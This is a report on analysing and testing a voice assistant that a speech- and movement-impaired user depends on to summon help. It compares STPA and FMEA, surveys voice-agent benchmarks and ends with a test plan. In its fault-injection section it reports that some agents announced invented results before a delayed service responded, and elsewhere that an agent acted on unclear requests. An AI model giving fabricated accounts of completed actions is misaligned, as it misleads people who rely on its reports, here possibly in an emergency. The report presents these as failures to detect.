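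- **When is it dangerous to place it too early, too late or in the wrong order?** The recogniser, the assistant and the phone service each allow 20 seconds for retries. Each limit is sensible, but Ruth waits a full minute. If the assistant instead calls before it has loaded her new address, the ambulance may go to the old one.
- **When is it dangerous to end the call too soon or keep it going too long?** The operator asks Ruth to hum for yes. The speaker's noise filter removes her hums, and a rule that ends silent calls hangs up on the operator. If the speaker instead stays connected to a voicemail system, it may block the operator's attempt to ring back.

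The team then looks for the causes of each unsafe action and turns them into requirements. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026), an STPA of a robot in breast screening, notes that engineers can write such requirements in testable form. Two for Ruth might be "The assistant must not end a call for help because the line is quiet" and "The first ring must come no more than 20 seconds after the help phrase." The second limits the time for the whole process, which none of the three separate limits did.

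Misleading feedback causes many failures. The software on NASA's Mars Polar Lander was supposed to stop the engines when sensors in the legs detected the ground. The sensors gave a false signal as the legs unfolded, and the software stopped the engines 40 metres above the ground. Engineers had known the sensors could do this but had left it out of the software's requirements. An assistant has the same kind of flaw if it treats a connected phone line as proof that a person has answered.

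In STPA, Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to list an unsafe action even if a safeguard exists, because the safeguard may not work. A team would therefore still list the missed help phrase even though Ruth also has a siren. They also hold that the four categories are provably complete, meaning that every unsafe action fits one of them, but a team can still fail to think of the noise filter.

### How much each method finds

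According to Leveson and Thomas, every comparison has shown that STPA finds all the causes that older methods find, and more, at a much lower cost. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) contradicts this. One researcher analysed a car's collision-avoidance system with STPA and found 22 hazards, while another used FMEA and found 21. By the paper's count, 13 hazards were common to both, nine came only from STPA and eight only from FMEA. STPA gave more detailed causes but, unlike FMEA, has no way to rank the risks.

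The paper's row-by-row list differs slightly. It matches only 11 of the STPA hazards, because two of those 11 correspond to two FMEA hazards each. By either count, the two researchers found 30 hazards between them, and each missed more than a quarter of the 30.

The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many hazards both analyses missed. If the analyses were independent and every hazard was equally easy to find, the total would be about $22 \times 21 / 13 \approx 36$ by the paper's count, or $22 \times 19 / 11 = 38$ by the list, so both would have missed six to eight hazards. The real number missed is probably higher, since both researchers would tend to find the obvious hazards. But with only one person using each method, we can't separate the effect of the method from that of the person.

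The two methods tend to miss different problems, which is a good reason to use both. A diagram of commands and feedback typically leaves out physical layout, so an STPA team could overlook that the speaker, the router and the alarm all plug into one extension lead. An FMEA team that lists each device's power supply would probably notice this. The same FMEA team could easily miss the problem with the noise filter, because FMEA looks for parts that fail and the filter is working as designed.

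### Published analyses of assistants, robots and alarms

Most published analyses address only part of Ruth's problem. The most detailed one covers the dressing robot, which takes spoken commands and was supposed to respond within a second. Delgado Bellamy and colleagues used STPA for the user's errors. For the robot's, they used a different method, considering what would happen if each step of its program did not occur, occurred when it shouldn't, came early or late, or produced a wrong value. They listed 105 hazards from robot errors and 41 from user errors.

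A second researcher then looked for gaps and found that the methods could miss the timing of actions that the user and robot perform together, the behaviour of relatives and pets, and effects that build up over months. To catch these gradual effects, the paper suggests adding the prompt "periodically", which might reveal that help given too often makes a person dependent on it. For an assistant, the same prompt could reveal that weekly false alarms teach Ruth's sister to ignore her phone.

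*The Dilemma of Decision-Making in the Real World* (2024) also uses STPA to study user errors, in this case when a robot hands over medicine. A team should be careful about applying the term "user error" to someone like Ruth. If it classifies her unclear "stop" that way, it may write instructions for her when it should add a switch.

Other work starts from ethical and privacy harms. *EHAZOP* (2024) describes a quick process for collecting ethical concerns about a home robot, such as privacy, autonomy and trust, from people with different perspectives. *Privacy Risk Assessment of Smart Home System Based on a STPA–FMEA Method* combines STPA and FMEA, but the risks it rates highest are spying on the home and tracking the user's location. Neither would directly lead a team to consider a call for help that never goes out.

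The analysis closest to a modern assistant is mcp-loxone's *Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA)* (2026), an open-source project's review of its own code, which lets AI assistants operate lights, door locks and security alarms. The analysis covers only the software between the assistant and the house, so a request that the assistant misheard would look like any other command at that point.

The best-known evidence on harm from voice assistants is an experiment by Bickmore, Trinh and colleagues (2018), *Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants for Medical Information*. They gave people medical problems to put to Siri, Alexa or Google Assistant and asked what they would do next. A later paper, *Mitigating Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants*, reports that 29% of the queries could have led to harm and 16% to death if someone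 had acted on the advice. Those assistants are long out of date, and the study concerned bad advice rather than failures to act, such as failing to place a call.

Formal analyses of medical alarms appear to be scarce. In *Safety for older adults using telecare*, home-care staff reported that many older people, especially those with dementia, did not understand or could not manage their mobile alarms. Such accounts reveal problems an engineer might never imagine, but staff can only report failures they heard about.

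### Who should do the analysis, and when to repeat it

Both methods take a lot of work. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) identifies cost, rather than doubts about STPA's value, as the main limit on its use, and presents a tool that uses language models for much of the analysis. The paper then applies STPA to such tools, because an engineer who trusts a fluent but incomplete list could overlook a hazard. Ruth's household has no engineer, but a language model could still draft the first table, and the people who know the bedroom could correct it.

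Those people should include Ruth. She knows that the radio drowns out the speaker and that her voice is weakest before dawn. Her carer knows which button visitors press by mistake, and her sister knows when she silences her own phone. An engineer working alone would have to guess all of this.

The team should review the table whenever something changes, such as a new router, a new carer, a software update or a decline in Ruth's speech. It should also mark which entries are guesses and test those, starting with the failures that could kill her and that nobody would notice.

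## How to test the behaviour

A failure table lists what could go wrong in Ruth's bedroom, but only testing can show how often it does. The tests need to measure more than how many tasks the assistant completes, because it could complete nine requests out of ten and still fail on every call for help.

### What to measure

| Measure | What counts |
|---|---|
| Silent failures | Attempts that bring no sound or light the user can notice within about five seconds, including those that never woke the speaker |
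| Dead ends | Sessions in which the user cannot go on without a phone, a screen or someone else's hands |
| Time to a person | Seconds from the user's first attempt until somebody accepts the call (voicemail does not count) |
| Wrong actions | Anything the assistant did that the user had not asked for, even if it later put it right |
| False alerts | Unneeded alerts that reached another person, per user per month |
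| Missed emergencies | Staged emergencies in which nobody learned that the user needed help |

Average answering time leaves out calls that never reach a person, so it looks better than it should. The share of all calls that a person answers within 60 seconds avoids this problem.

Tests should count wrong actions separately, because an assistant can take one and still reach the user's goal. *Voice Agents under Acoustic Stress* (Ivry, Chang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that sends a parcel to the wrong address, then cancels the order and places the right one. The paper's scoring method, TRACE, records that the user reached the goal but still fails the run. If Ruth's speaker rang a relative she fears and then hung up, that run should fail too.

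Testers should report every measure for each speaker and for the worst-served group, as well as on average. But the worst figure among several groups is partly due to chance. If ten groups all have a true failure rate of 5% and each gets 20 trials, there is a 54% chance that at least one group will show a rate of 15% or more. The team should therefore test the worst-looking group again with new trials before drawing conclusions about it.

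### Playing recordings of atypical speech

The cheapest test is to put a loudspeaker on Ruth's pillow and play recordings of her requests at the volume of her voice, while a computer logs what the smart speaker does. The recordings should include the wake word, the help phrase and short replies such as "yes" and "stop". Ruth doesn't have to be there, so the test can run all night, and the company can use the same recordings to test the next version of the software.

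Few published tests of voice agents check the agent's actions or use real voices. *Evaluating Real-Time Voice Agents* (Negi, Rawat and Jain, 2026) reviewed 91 evaluations and found that only 13 checked what an agent had done, for example by inspecting a database afterwards. Of the 21 benchmarks that measured task results, only five used real human speech. One of these, *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026), uses 100 recordings from 12 people, mostly made on built-in microphones. It follows each request with 30 seconds of sound from the speaker's own room, so that the background does not suddenly vanish when the person stops talking.

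Playing each recording twice, with and without the radio on, shows how much the radio adds to the failures. If the help phrase fails 20% of the time with the radio and 18% without it, turning the radio down will prevent few of the failures. Ivry and colleagues recommend this pairing, but warn that a test with noise only in the opening request can miss failures in the user's later replies. Ruth's "yes" should therefore come from a recording made in the same conditions as her request.

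Testing with recordings shows little about how a conversation would go, because a recording cannot rephrase a request or give up. The results will also overstate how well the assistant performs if Ruth made all the recordings on good afternoons. She should decide who may keep them, and the team must set the smart speaker to call a test number before playing the help phrase.

### Simulated users

A simulated user is a program that plays the person's part. A language model writes each line and a synthetic voice speaks it, so a company can run thousands of conversations without tiring human testers. To resemble Ruth, the program should mishear some of the assistant's replies, speak more faintly after each failed attempt and sometimes fall silent.

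Existing simulated users are easier to deal with than real ones. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulated caller for 278 customer-service tasks. The caller reads a transcript of the assistant's replies, so it can't mishear them, and the paper acknowledges that it is more patient than a real caller. How simulated users behave affects the results. In *HoosierHelp* (2026), a test of agents that help people find social services, simulated users who contradicted themselves were the hardest to serve. When users rambled, the agent had to separate their needs from irrelevant detail.

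The simulated user can also make mistakes. In a check covering four systems, *EVA-Bench* discarded and repeated 12% of conversations, almost always because the simulated user had strayed from its instructions. A team that skipped this check would blame the assistant for some of these mistakes.

Simulation is good at finding faults in the logic of a conversation, such as a question that repeats forever if nobody answers. It can't estimate how often Ruth will get through, because her simulated voice and reactions are guesses.

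### What the voice-agent benchmarks found

Most benchmarks of spoken language-model agents from 2025 and 2026 use simulated callers. Ray and colleagues tested assistants from Google, OpenAI and xAI. The assistants completed 31–51% of tasks with clear audio and 26–38% with noise, accents and interruptions, while a model working in text completed 85%. On the shopping tasks, accents alone lowered xAI's score from 48% to 30% and Google's from 45% to 44%. The accents were synthetic, so these figures are only a rough guide to real speakers.

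Scores have risen quickly since then. Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, says in its progress report *τ-voice* that the best score rose from 30% in August 2025 to 67% in April 2026. *Joi-Bench-Task* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-Live-1 had reached 84.7% on the English tasks by October. But results depend on who runs the test. *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders* reports that Artificial Analysis measured 52.1% for the xAI model that Sierra lists at 67%.

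Averages also overstate how dependable an assistant is. *EVA-Bench* gave 12 systems five attempts at each task. GPT-Realtime-1.5, the most consistent on accuracy, passed at least one attempt on 71% of tasks, but its estimated chance of passing all five was 28%. A French accent combined with café noise cut task completion by 19 points in systems that first transcribe speech into text, but by less than five points on average in models that take in audio directly. Many of the transcribing systems also failed to answer short utterances, which is a concern for a user who relies on words like "yes" and "help".

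Lin and colleagues also found that Google's Gemini Live 3.1 gave no response at all in 22 of 100 scenarios, while the best system they tested completed 60%. In *DuplexWorld*, Bhosale, Rajgarhia and colleagues (2026) ran 3,825 conversations over simulated phone lines, most of them noisy, and the best system completed 49% of tasks. Their results also show that an assistant can handle conversation well and still fail at almost every task. Amazon's Nova 2 Sonic took turns quite well and was the best at ignoring background distractions, yet completed about 1% of tasks.

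Interruptions can make an assistant leave out information, which is a less obvious kind of loss. He and colleagues interrupted five agents as the agents read out results. GPT-Live-1 left out 3.5% of the information, but the other four left out between 23% and 79%. If Ruth coughs while the assistant is telling her who is coming, she may never hear the rest. *IHBench* (Salimi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared 27 model configurations and found that open-weight models (those anyone can download) handled interruptions worse than closed ones. As conversations grew longer, the open-weight models also deteriorated about 3.3 times as fast as the closed ones.

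None of these benchmarks tests how an assistant behaves when the user has no fallback. *DuplexWorld* comes closest, because its callers have already failed with self-service and the agent may not transfer them to anyone else. But if the infrastructure fails, *DuplexWorld* reruns the conversation instead of scoring the failure. In *τ-Voice*, a caller who gets no reply to two check-ins hangs up, perhaps saying "I'll try calling back later". The services in *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* answer instantly and never go down. *VoiceAgentBench* (2025) uses more than 6,000 synthetic spoken queries to test whether an agent picks the right tools and refuses harmful requests.

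A benchmark could easily add the condition that the assistant is the user's only interface. It would fail any run in which the assistant tells the caller to use an app, visit a website or ring back later, and it would score runs that hit an outage instead of repeating them.

### Causing faults on purpose

Testers should cause each fault in the failure table before a request, between the request and the reply, and during a call. They should disconnect the broadband but leave the router's Wi-Fi on, because the speaker may then appear to be connected. They should also delay the cloud's replies by two, ten and 60 seconds, and run the battery from full to flat instead of trusting its indicator.

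*AgentCheck* (Mazumder, 2026) presents a similar tool for agents working in text. It records the replies an agent gets from outside services, then reruns the task with one of 12 kinds of fault. The developer can then test a fix against exactly the same fault. The best of five agents passed 105 of 120 scenarios and the weakest passed 77. Most failures were silent, with the agent confidently using wrong information. Automatic retries raised the weakest agent's success rate after timeouts from as little as 30% to 100%, but did not help when data was out of date.

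*ReliabilityBench* (2026) labels each fault by whether a retry can succeed. The hardest faults to notice are plausible wrong answers, which *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) tests separately from crashes and timeouts. In Ruth's case, testers could create such a fault by letting voicemail answer a call.

Delays can also lead an assistant to make things up. He and colleagues made some services take 60 seconds. After users changed their requests, xAI's and Google's agents sometimes announced invented results before the service had finished. Testers should therefore compare what the assistant says with the phone company's log.

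A passed test can also mislead. *SSCBench* (2026) points out that two runs with the same fault and outcome may differ in what the agent could find out along the way. If the broadband comes back before the speaker tries its mobile connection, the call goes through and the tester may wrongly credit the backup, so the log should show which path the call took.

Causing faults on purpose can test whether a planned fallback works, but it won't measure how often the broadband fails or reveal faults that nobody thought to cause. The team should start in an empty flat. In Ruth's home, they should cut a connection only while someone sits with her and a separate alarm is working.

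### A hidden person playing the assistant

Before a company builds a feature, a researcher in another room can act it out by typing replies that a synthetic voice speaks. This is called a *Wizard of Oz* study. The team could use it to learn whether people understand "I'll call your sister unless you say no", and whether ten seconds gives them enough time to object. If the wording confuses the first participant, the team can change it before the second arrives.

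The hidden researcher will probably understand dysarthric speech and odd requests better than the software would. To keep the test realistic, the researcher should see only the recogniser's transcript, follow written rules and reply no faster than the software could. Even then, the study does not measure how reliable the finished product will be.

People may tell a machine things they wouldn't tell a stranger. Before the test, the team should tell participants that a researcher can hear them and that some of the system may be simulated. Afterwards, it should explain who was answering and delete the recordings of anyone who asks.

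### Trials with phones and screens out of reach

Anyone with a phone in their pocket can easily overlook dead ends. In these trials, people with disabilities try to complete tasks using only the assistant, with their phones and screens out of reach. They might call for help, stop a call to the wrong person or find out what still works after the internet fails. Participants without disabilities are a poor substitute, because someone imitating slurred speech can stop whenever it becomes inconvenient.

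Test results change when participants can still use their usual tools. *Morae* (2025) describes screen-reader users trying an agent that operates apps for them. They completed 40% of tasks with the agent and 25% with a screen reader alone, and preferred to use the two together. The agent often went ahead when it was unclear what the person wanted. Someone with a screen reader may be able to find and undo such a choice, but Ruth would be stuck with it.

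Taking away a participant's phone removes a real way to get help, so a researcher should stay in the room with the phone. The researcher and participant should agree on a stop signal that doesn't go through the assistant, such as raised eyebrows. If the participant uses a ventilator, somebody who knows the machine must be there too. The researcher should announce every staged emergency in advance, and nobody should have to act breathless. Sessions should be short, and anyone who stops early should get full pay.

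A trial with ten people can reveal dead ends but can't show precisely how often they occur. It will also miss what happens at 3 a.m., when the participant is tired and nobody is watching.

### Months at home

A long home deployment includes nights and can reveal gradual changes, such as a carer moving the speaker, Ruth's voice weakening over the winter or her sister starting to ignore the assistant's calls. It also captures television speech and requests for functions the assistant lacks, as Schneider and colleagues' smartwatch data did.

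A device's log leaves out anything the device didn't detect. To count missed wake words, the team could ask Ruth every evening whether any request had gone unanswered. A second recorder would be more accurate, but it would also capture carers and visitors. They would have to agree to it, and Ruth should be able to have it paused.

During the trial of the new assistant, Ruth should keep any alarm she already has, and her carers should keep visiting. The team should decide in advance when to stop the trial, for example after two failed test calls in a week. Someone has to read the logs daily, because a participant who has stopped talking to the speaker may be in trouble.

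### How many trials are enough

Suppose a speaker fails with probability $p$ on each independent trial. The chance that it gets through $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which such a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If an assistant completes 30 trials without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 10%. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 trials without a failure, or more if any failures occur.

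| Failures seen | Trials needed to show a rate below 5% | Trials needed to show a rate below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |

These numbers assume that the trials are independent. Running all 299 trials with one recording, or in one afternoon, mostly shows how the assistant handles that recording or that afternoon's conditions. Playing ten different recordings a day for a month would give far better evidence.

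Even then, the result would apply only to Ruth. Raja and colleagues found that the same kind of training can leave one dysarthric speaker with few errors and another with an error in every second word. To draw conclusions about other people, the company has to test more speakers and count each person as one result. If ten randomly chosen speakers all do well, the same calculation gives $1-0.05^{1/10} \approx 0.26$, so the assistant could still fail badly for about a quarter of the people it is meant for, however many trials each speaker completed.

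### Why waiting for real emergencies doesn't work

Testers have to stage emergencies to measure how often the speaker misses them. If Ruth urgently needs help six times a year, collecting 299 real calls would take about 50 years. A hundred similar households would produce that many in six months, but they would be relying on an untested speaker meanwhile. The software would probably change before the count was complete, and some failures would go uncounted because nobody knew about the call.

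Every quiet day is a test for false alerts. If a speaker goes 90 days without a false alert, the 95% upper bound on its false alert rate is about three per 90 days, or one a month.

### Testing the call for help

Nobody should test whether an assistant can call 911, 999 or 112 by placing a real call unless the emergency centre has agreed to it. A company can do most of the testing on a closed phone network where its own staff answer those numbers. The staff can also act out difficult cases, such as an operator who can't understand the caller or a voicemail greeting that sounds like a person.

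Testing at home with a service's own test function avoids burdening emergency centres. Amazon recommends testing Emergency Assist monthly by saying "Alexa, test emergency helpline", and allows more frequent tests. A caller who stays on the line can talk to a live agent, and should explain that the call is a test. Ruth could use this to find out whether an agent understands her, with her carer nearby in case the agent mistakes the test for a real call.

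Amazon's *Test Urgent Response Using Alexa Emergency Assist* gives another phrase, "Alexa, test urgent response", and says that an automated system answers. The household should try both phrases and write down what works. Amazon also advises making a test call from every device.

A successful test doesn't show that the speaker will recognise "call for help", the phrase Ruth needs in an emergency. It might recognise "test emergency helpline" every time and "call for help" only half the time. A better design would let her announce a test and then say "call for help", which the speaker would send to the automated system for the next two minutes. If she said it again after hearing that the test had worked, the speaker should treat the call as real.

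The smoke-alarm feature needs a separate test, which Ruth can't do alone. The feature is off by default. Somebody has to switch it on in the app, hold down the detector's test button for at least 30 seconds and check a phone for the notification.

Monthly tests are good at finding dead equipment, but twelve successes in a year are still consistent with a failure rate as high as 22%. Having an agent talk to the user in every test would be expensive. If a million households tested monthly and each call took a minute, agents would spend 200,000 hours a year on tests. Most tests should therefore end at the automated system, with a live conversation once or twice a year and after any change in Ruth's speech.

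### Testing again after each update

An update can improve an assistant on average and still break what Ruth depends on. In tests by Lin and colleagues, Gemini Live 3.1 completed more scenarios than version 2.5 (54% against 49%) but responded in fewer (78% against 92%). In tests by He and colleagues, the difference between two OpenAI models was larger. After a user asked for a pause, Realtime 1.5 went back to its unfinished report 80% of the time, compared with 5% for the newer Realtime 2.

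The company should therefore play the same recordings to the old and new versions and look at every request that used to work and now fails. At 30 seconds each, 299 recordings take two and a half hours, so this is practical even for weekly updates. The test should cover changes to the recogniser, the language model, the software around them and the phone service. People who depend on the speaker should get the update last.

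The recordings must stay out of the training data. If the company trains the recogniser on Ruth's 299 test phrases, it may learn those recordings and still fail when she says a new phrase.

### A test plan for Ruth

The plan below is for a speaker with a help phrase, a battery, a mobile connection and a head switch. All calls go to a staffed test line, except in the monthly check. The thresholds are suggestions, and Ruth should agree to them before testing starts.

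| Test | Method | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded help phrase | 299 different recordings made over a month, some at night and some when she is tired, half of them played with the radio on | No silent failures, and at most eight recordings that fail to start a call |
| Live help phrase | Ruth calls from her bed 59 times over a month, with a carer present | The first ring comes within 20 seconds and a person answers within 60 seconds, every time |
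| Faults | Each fault in the failure table, ten times, then pairs of faults that could occur together | The speaker announces every fault it can detect, and the help phrase or the head switch still gets through |
| Dead ends | Ruth and ten other people with impaired speech and movement do set tasks without phones or screens | Nobody gets stuck while calling for help, and the team fixes and retests every other dead end |
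| Wrong actions | 299 recordings of everyday requests, coughs and unclear replies | The front door never unlocks by mistake, and Ruth can stop any wrong call by voice or switch |
| False alerts | 90 days in her home, with her usual radio and visitors | No false alert reaches her contacts |
| Monthly check | Ruth places a test call by voice, then again by switch with the router unplugged | Both calls connect, and her sister confirms that her own number still works |
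| Updates | The recorded tests and the faults again, before the update reaches Ruth | Every criterion still holds, and no help recording that used to start a call now fails |

Eight failures in 299 recordings would still show that the help phrase fails less than 5% of the time. But it could fail almost that often, which is too often for Ruth to rely on the phrase alone, so she also needs the switch. The switch should have its own test of 59 presses, because she may miss it when she has slid down the bed.

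Strict criteria will sometimes reject a good speaker. A speaker that fails silently once in a thousand attempts has a 26% chance of doing so at least once in 299 attempts. The team could plan for 473 recordings and allow one failure, but it has to decide this before seeing the results.

The team also must not repeat a failed test unchanged until the speaker passes. A speaker that fails 1% of the time has a 5% chance of getting through 299 trials without a failure, but a 40% chance of doing so at least once in ten attempts. After a failure, the team should find the cause, fix it and test again with new recordings. Until the speaker passes, Ruth keeps whatever alarm she already has.
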